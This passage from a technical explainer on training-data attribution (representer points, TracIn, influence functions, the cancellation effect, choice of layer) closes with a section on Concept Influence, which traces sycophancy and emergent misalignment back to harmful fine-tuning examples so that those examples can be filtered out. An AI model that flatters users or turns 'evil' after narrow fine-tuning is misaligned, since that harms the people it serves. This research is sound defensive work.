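Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one training image raised the chance of classifying one test image correctly by at least 0.15. When they retrained the full network, they found 1,015 pairs, and the two images in most pairs looked alike. When they removed the training images in these pairs and retrained the network, accuracy on the affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. When they refitted only the last layer, they found 457 pairs, and the images in most of them had no visible similarity. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the 1,015 pairs also had to include a memorized training image.

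Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that this procedure estimates an example's influence for a training algorithm and architecture, averaged over many runs, whereas representer values explain one network. Each copy was also trained without 30% of the data, which probably made single images matter more because their near-duplicates were often missing. But both points apply equally to the refitted last layers, so they cannot explain the gap between 18,099 and 38.

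### What the last-layer sum does explain

For the last layer as it stands, the sum accounts for the whole logit, because the features already carry what the earlier layers learned. But it credits the value of good features to the examples in the sum, which may not be the ones that taught the network those features.

The reply is strongest when the developer trained only the last layer. Deleting one of the 200 bird photographs cannot change a frozen feature extractor, so refitting the last layer is the same as repeating the developer's whole training procedure. The developer can then get a full answer to which photographs support a score, although a photograph's share is still not the same as the effect of removing it. The gorilla sex and age classifiers described earlier were trained this way.

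For a network trained end to end, representer values can still show how much each labelled example contributes to the last layer's weights, given the features. They cannot show which data led the network to treat two images as similar, or whether the network would make the same mistake if retrained without certain examples. An auditor checking whether a company's photographs contributed to a pretrained network would find no term for any of them in a sum over the fine-tuning data, even if those photographs strongly influenced the features.

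### The cancellation effect

Yeh and colleagues made a separate criticism in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, arguing that the last layer's weights inflate influence scores because nearly every training example affects them. When the examples' effects oppose one another, the weights hardly change, yet each example still gets a large score. Yeh and colleagues called this the cancellation effect.

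The cancellation ratio measures how much the training examples' pushes on the weights cancel out. It is the total size of the pushes divided by the total distance the weights moved, both summed over the checkpoints saved during training. The size of a push is the learning rate times the length of one example's gradient. If ten examples each push a weight up by 1 and nine each push it down by 1, the pushes total 19 but the weight moves by 1, so the ratio is 19.

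They computed this ratio for a small convolutional network that sorted AGnews articles into four classes. They also calculated TracIn separately for each layer and ran deletion tests. As before, AUC-DEL₊ should be low and AUC-DEL₋ high:

| Layer | Gradient similarity | Cancellation ratio | AUC-DEL₊ | AUC-DEL₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
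| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |

Gradient similarity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of two different texts. Yeh and colleagues attribute its rise toward the last layer to "shared logic". By that layer, the network has reduced each article to a few features that many articles share. In the first layer, only articles containing a word affect that word's weights.

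The numbers are consistent with this explanation, but four layers of one network are weak evidence for it. The ratio in the last layer is only 1.6 times that in the first, and the layer with the highest ratio did not have the worst AUC-DEL₋.

The evidence on bias parameters is more persuasive. Every example updates the biases, and the ratio for the biases was over six times that for the weights. The network had only 102 biases among 21,222 parameters (not counting the word embeddings), yet leaving them out of TracIn improved AUC-DEL₊ from −0.036 to −0.065 and AUC-DEL₋ from 0.011 to 0.046. This is a reason to be wary of handling the bias in representer points by appending a constant 1 to the feature vectors, which adds an example's coefficient to its contribution to the output for every input.

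Representer values can largely cancel each other out. When the one-weight model from earlier sections is fitted to its targets, its two examples have shares of −6 and 12. Their absolute values add up to 18, three times the output of 6. The negative share is needed, since the sum would be wrong without it. But when there are thousands of large opposing values, the top few explain little about why the model produced that total.

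### Deletion tests on text classifiers

Yeh and colleagues proposed applying TracIn to the word embeddings instead, the lists of numbers that a language model looks up for each word. For every word that a training text and a test text share, the method multiplies the two texts' gradients with respect to that word's embedding, then adds up the results.

The gradients pass through all the higher layers, so they depend on a word's context as well as on the word itself. In one example, the word "not" contributed 0.34 when both texts used it to negate something and had the same label, but −0.05 when one text used it in the phrase "not only".

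They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on 50,000 texts per task. For each test input they removed between 10 and 100 training texts and retrained ten times. Each cell gives AUC-DEL₊ followed by AUC-DEL₋:

| Ranking | Toxicity, BERT | AGnews, BERT | Toxicity, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representer points | −0.008, 0.021 | −0.016, 0.028 | −0.004, 0.012 |
| Influence functions, last layer | −0.008, 0.014 | −0.018, 0.033 | −0.011, 0.023 |
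| TracIn, last layer | −0.013, 0.023 | −0.021, 0.028 | 0.001, 0.003 |
| TracIn, word embeddings | −0.100, 0.149 | −0.166, 0.130 | −0.030, 0.033 |
| Word overlap | −0.067, 0.063 | −0.090, 0.072 | −0.001, 0.006 |

With BERT, removing texts chosen through the word embeddings had 5 to 12 times the effect of removing those chosen by representer points. The standard deviations were at most 0.007, so the difference is clear. With RoBERTa, the standard deviations were between 0.013 and 0.027, about as large as the gaps between methods, so the ranking is uncertain.

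The three last-layer methods use different coefficients, and one of them uses the Hessian, but they all did about equally badly with BERT. This suggests that the problem is the features they share. The method in the last row keeps the error terms of last-layer TracIn but replaces the similarity with a standard measure of word overlap that gives more weight to rare words. This crude similarity worked much better than the last-layer one on both BERT tasks in the table, which supports the same explanation.

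Word overlap did not help on MNLI, where one negation can reverse the correct answer. TracIn on the word embeddings still worked there, in a faster version that used only the ten positions with the largest gradients in each text. It scored −0.198 and 0.169, compared with 0.006 and 0.026 for last-layer TracIn. These tests did not include representer points, and they took 19,800 fine-tuning runs of over five hours each, or about 12 years of processor time.

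The embedding method can compare even texts that have no words in common, because every text begins and ends with the same markers, and the gradients for these markers depend on the whole text. To test this, the researchers ranked only the 5,000 comments that shared the fewest words with the test comment, and kept the embeddings fixed during training. The embedding method scored −0.018 and 0.026, and representer points scored −0.008 and 0.007. When the embeddings could change during training, none of the tested versions of TracIn found useful examples among these comments.

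Another experiment tested whether removing training texts could correct 40 mistakes that BERT had made with low confidence. Removing 50 opposing texts corrected a mistake 73% of the time when the embedding method chose them and 33% of the time when last-layer influence functions did. Retraining without removing anything corrected 30%, so removing the texts chosen by the last-layer method made almost no difference.

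Last-layer rankings sometimes succeed. In Pezeshkpour and colleagues' removal test on film reviews, removing the texts with the highest representer values sharply lowered BERT's confidence. Yeh and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to classifiers trained as a whole. They did not study models that generate text or models in which only the last layer is fine-tuned. In the latter, the fine-tuning examples do not change the earlier layers, so last-layer attribution misses no influence there.

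### The dispute over layers

In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) challenged both the explanation and the recommendation to use word embeddings. They flipped 20% of the labels in eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with up to 4,500 training examples each, and fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They scored each example by its effect on a validation set, using TracIn, cosine similarity between gradients, or DataInf, which approximates influence functions. They then removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores, retrained, and measured test accuracy. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

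The cancellation ratio predicted accuracy poorly, although the embeddings had the lowest average ratios. Within each group of layers, the rank correlation between ratio and accuracy stayed between -0.3 and 0.3. In Llama, the classification head (the last layer or layers, which output the class scores) had a lower ratio than any group of attention layers, yet it was the worst place to compute attribution scores.

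Weights with high cancellation can be useful. Suppose a mislabelled example pushes a weight up by 5 and a correctly labelled one pushes it down by 5. The weight doesn't move, so the ratio is infinite, but the direction of the push separates the two examples perfectly. Vitel and Chhabra have a related theorem that adding a weight with high cancellation can widen the gap between a noisy and a clean example for some validation input. They acknowledge that it can also narrow the gap, so the theorem shows that such weights shouldn't always be excluded, but not how often they help.

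The researchers conclude that middle attention layers are generally the best choice, although the results varied by model. The first half of the attention layers did best in Mistral, and the later layers often did best in RoBERTa-Large. In Llama, no layer group beat removing examples at random when the researchers averaged the scores over the validation set.

The head did badly with every model and method under averaging, in agreement with the 2022 paper. But much of this came from the averaging itself. Vitel and Chhabra also tried a voting scheme, in which each correctly classified validation example votes against the training examples with the lowest scores for it. These are some of the test accuracies for Mistral, in percent:

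| Examples removed | QNLI | SST-2 | MNLI | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn on the head, averaged | 71.0 | 74.1 | 68.6 | 75.3 |
| TracIn on the head, by vote | 83.8 | 90.3 | 79.3 | 75.4 |
| TracIn on the first quarter of attention layers, by vote | 83.5 | 89.2 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
| Random | 76.9 | 80.8 | 73.2 | 77.9 |
| All flipped labels | 87.1 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 83.4 |

With averaging, the head did worse than random removal on all four tasks. Voting moved it from twelfth place to a tie for first with several other combinations of method and layer, though it still did worse than random removal on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment. The head's gradients therefore contained useful information about wrong labels, but a few large scores had probably obscured it in the average.

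These experiments tested gradient scores, so only part of the result applies to representer points. For a single linear last layer, the TracIn score for two examples is the inner product of their feature vectors times the inner product of their error vectors. Representer values use the same similarity between features, with a coefficient in place of the error term. The voting result is therefore some evidence that last-layer similarities can help find bad data, but because the experiment pooled scores over a whole validation set, it isn't evidence that they explain single predictions.

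The two experiments also had different goals. Yeh and colleagues removed training texts to change one prediction of a BERT or RoBERTa classifier at a time, while Vitel and Chhabra removed 30% of a noisy dataset to raise overall accuracy. Vitel and Chhabra also froze the word embeddings during fine-tuning, so they computed embedding gradients for weights that never changed. This may have put the embedding method at a disadvantage.

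Vitel and Chhabra ran another test that comes closer to the similarity part of a representer value. They gave Qwen and Mistral grammar and maths instructions and checked whether a test instruction's most influential training examples belonged to the same category. One of the methods compared the models' internal activations directly, without gradients or coefficients. Across methods, the first and last attention layers usually did worse than those in between, and results often peaked around layers 20 to 24, out of 28 in Qwen and 32 in Mistral. If that pattern holds more widely, the last layer is a poor place to measure similarity of meaning, even though it is convenient for computing an exact sum.

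### Language models that generate text

A model that generates text has an output layer with one row for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The model predicts the next token at every position in the training text, so each position is a separate training example with its own vector of coefficients, one for each token in the vocabulary.

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each feature vector has 4,096 entries, so the output layer has about 410 million weights. Fine-tuning on 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each gives 2 million positions and 200 billion coefficients, which would take up 800 gigabytes. The feature vectors take up only 33 gigabytes, and a developer can recompute the coefficients for one token from them if the softmax's sum of exponentials is stored for each position. Storage is therefore manageable for fine-tuning data.

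The method is much less practical for pretraining data. For 10 trillion tokens, the feature vectors alone would take up about 160 petabytes. The refit also takes a lot of computation. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this output layer would hold about 6% of the weights, so computing its gradient over the full dataset about 17 times would take as much computation as the original training run. Getting the gradient very close to zero could take many more passes.

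Without a refit, the theorem is unlikely to apply, because developers usually stop pretraining well short of a stationary point. Some models also use the same matrix to look up input tokens and to score output tokens. The gradient for that matrix then includes a term from the input side, so the proof no longer gives each row as a weighted sum of feature vectors. Refitting a separate output matrix avoids this problem, but the result is again a surrogate for the original model.

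Fine-tuning often leaves the output layer unchanged. LoRA, a common method, freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices, usually in the attention layers or other hidden layers. If the output layer stays frozen, the fine-tuning data affect the model only by changing its features. A developer could still fit a new output layer to these data and decompose its logits, but the shares would describe the fitting of that new layer, which was not part of the model's training.

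Logits are also awkward to explain, because a user is more likely to ask why the model wrote "Paris" instead of "Lyon" than why "Paris" had a logit of 14. The comparison is easy to handle, since the difference between two logits splits exactly into differences between representer values. The probability of a whole answer does not split this way, because softmax is not linear. Garima and colleagues also note that it is unclear how to use representer points to explain the loss on a test example. For an answer of 200 tokens, the method gives 200 separate sums, each over millions of positions. Adding up the shares of all positions in a document shortens the list, but positive and negative shares within the same document may cancel.

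### Attribution to a concept

Many questions about a language model concern a general behavior rather than a particular token. For example, a developer might want to know which training data made a model flatter its users, which it can do in many different wordings. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) therefore attributes a direction in the model's internal activations, rather than a specific answer, to the training data. This direction can come from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognize a concept from the activations.

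If a(x) is the activations at a chosen layer and v is the concept's direction, then v·a(x) measures how strongly the concept is present. Concept Influence replaces the gradient of the test loss in the influence function with the gradient of v·a(x) and keeps the rest of the formula, including the inverse Hessian. This gradient covers parameters below the chosen layer, so the method can credit a fine-tuning example for changing the features.

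If a developer fitted the probe with an L2 penalty, they could use the last-layer theorem to split v·a(x) exactly among the texts used to fit the probe. Those texts would show how the developer defined "flattery", but not how the model learned to flatter.

Kowal and colleagues derive two methods that need less computation by dropping parts of the formula. "Projection difference" takes the activations for a training answer, subtracts those for the model's own answer to the same prompt, and projects the result onto v. "Vector filter" omits the subtraction and computes v·a for the training answer. It resembles a representer value without its coefficient, with the concept in place of the test input. Like the coefficient, the subtraction in projection difference reduces the score of examples that the model already reproduces.

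Scoring 1,000 training examples took the following times, not counting the preparation of the inverse Hessian:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

The researchers tested these methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful. They then removed the highest-ranked examples, retrained, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions across the datasets.

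The methods that needed little compute were competitive when the harmful data resembled the test prompts, as with bad medical advice. They were less reliable when it looked unrelated, as with wrong solutions to maths problems, where vector filter sometimes failed entirely. Kowal and colleagues point out that these methods measure how well the activations align with the concept before fine-tuning and ignore the effect of removing an example. Like representer values, they are limited by taking the features as fixed.

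Despite that limitation, the result on real data was good. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a set of volunteer-written conversations, about 2% to 3% of them toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. A developer filtering a fine-tuning set may therefore not need an exact sum or an inverse Hessian, provided the harmful data resemble the behaviour in question and retraining confirms the benefit. None of these methods ranks the pretraining data, from which the model learned the features that the concept direction relies on.
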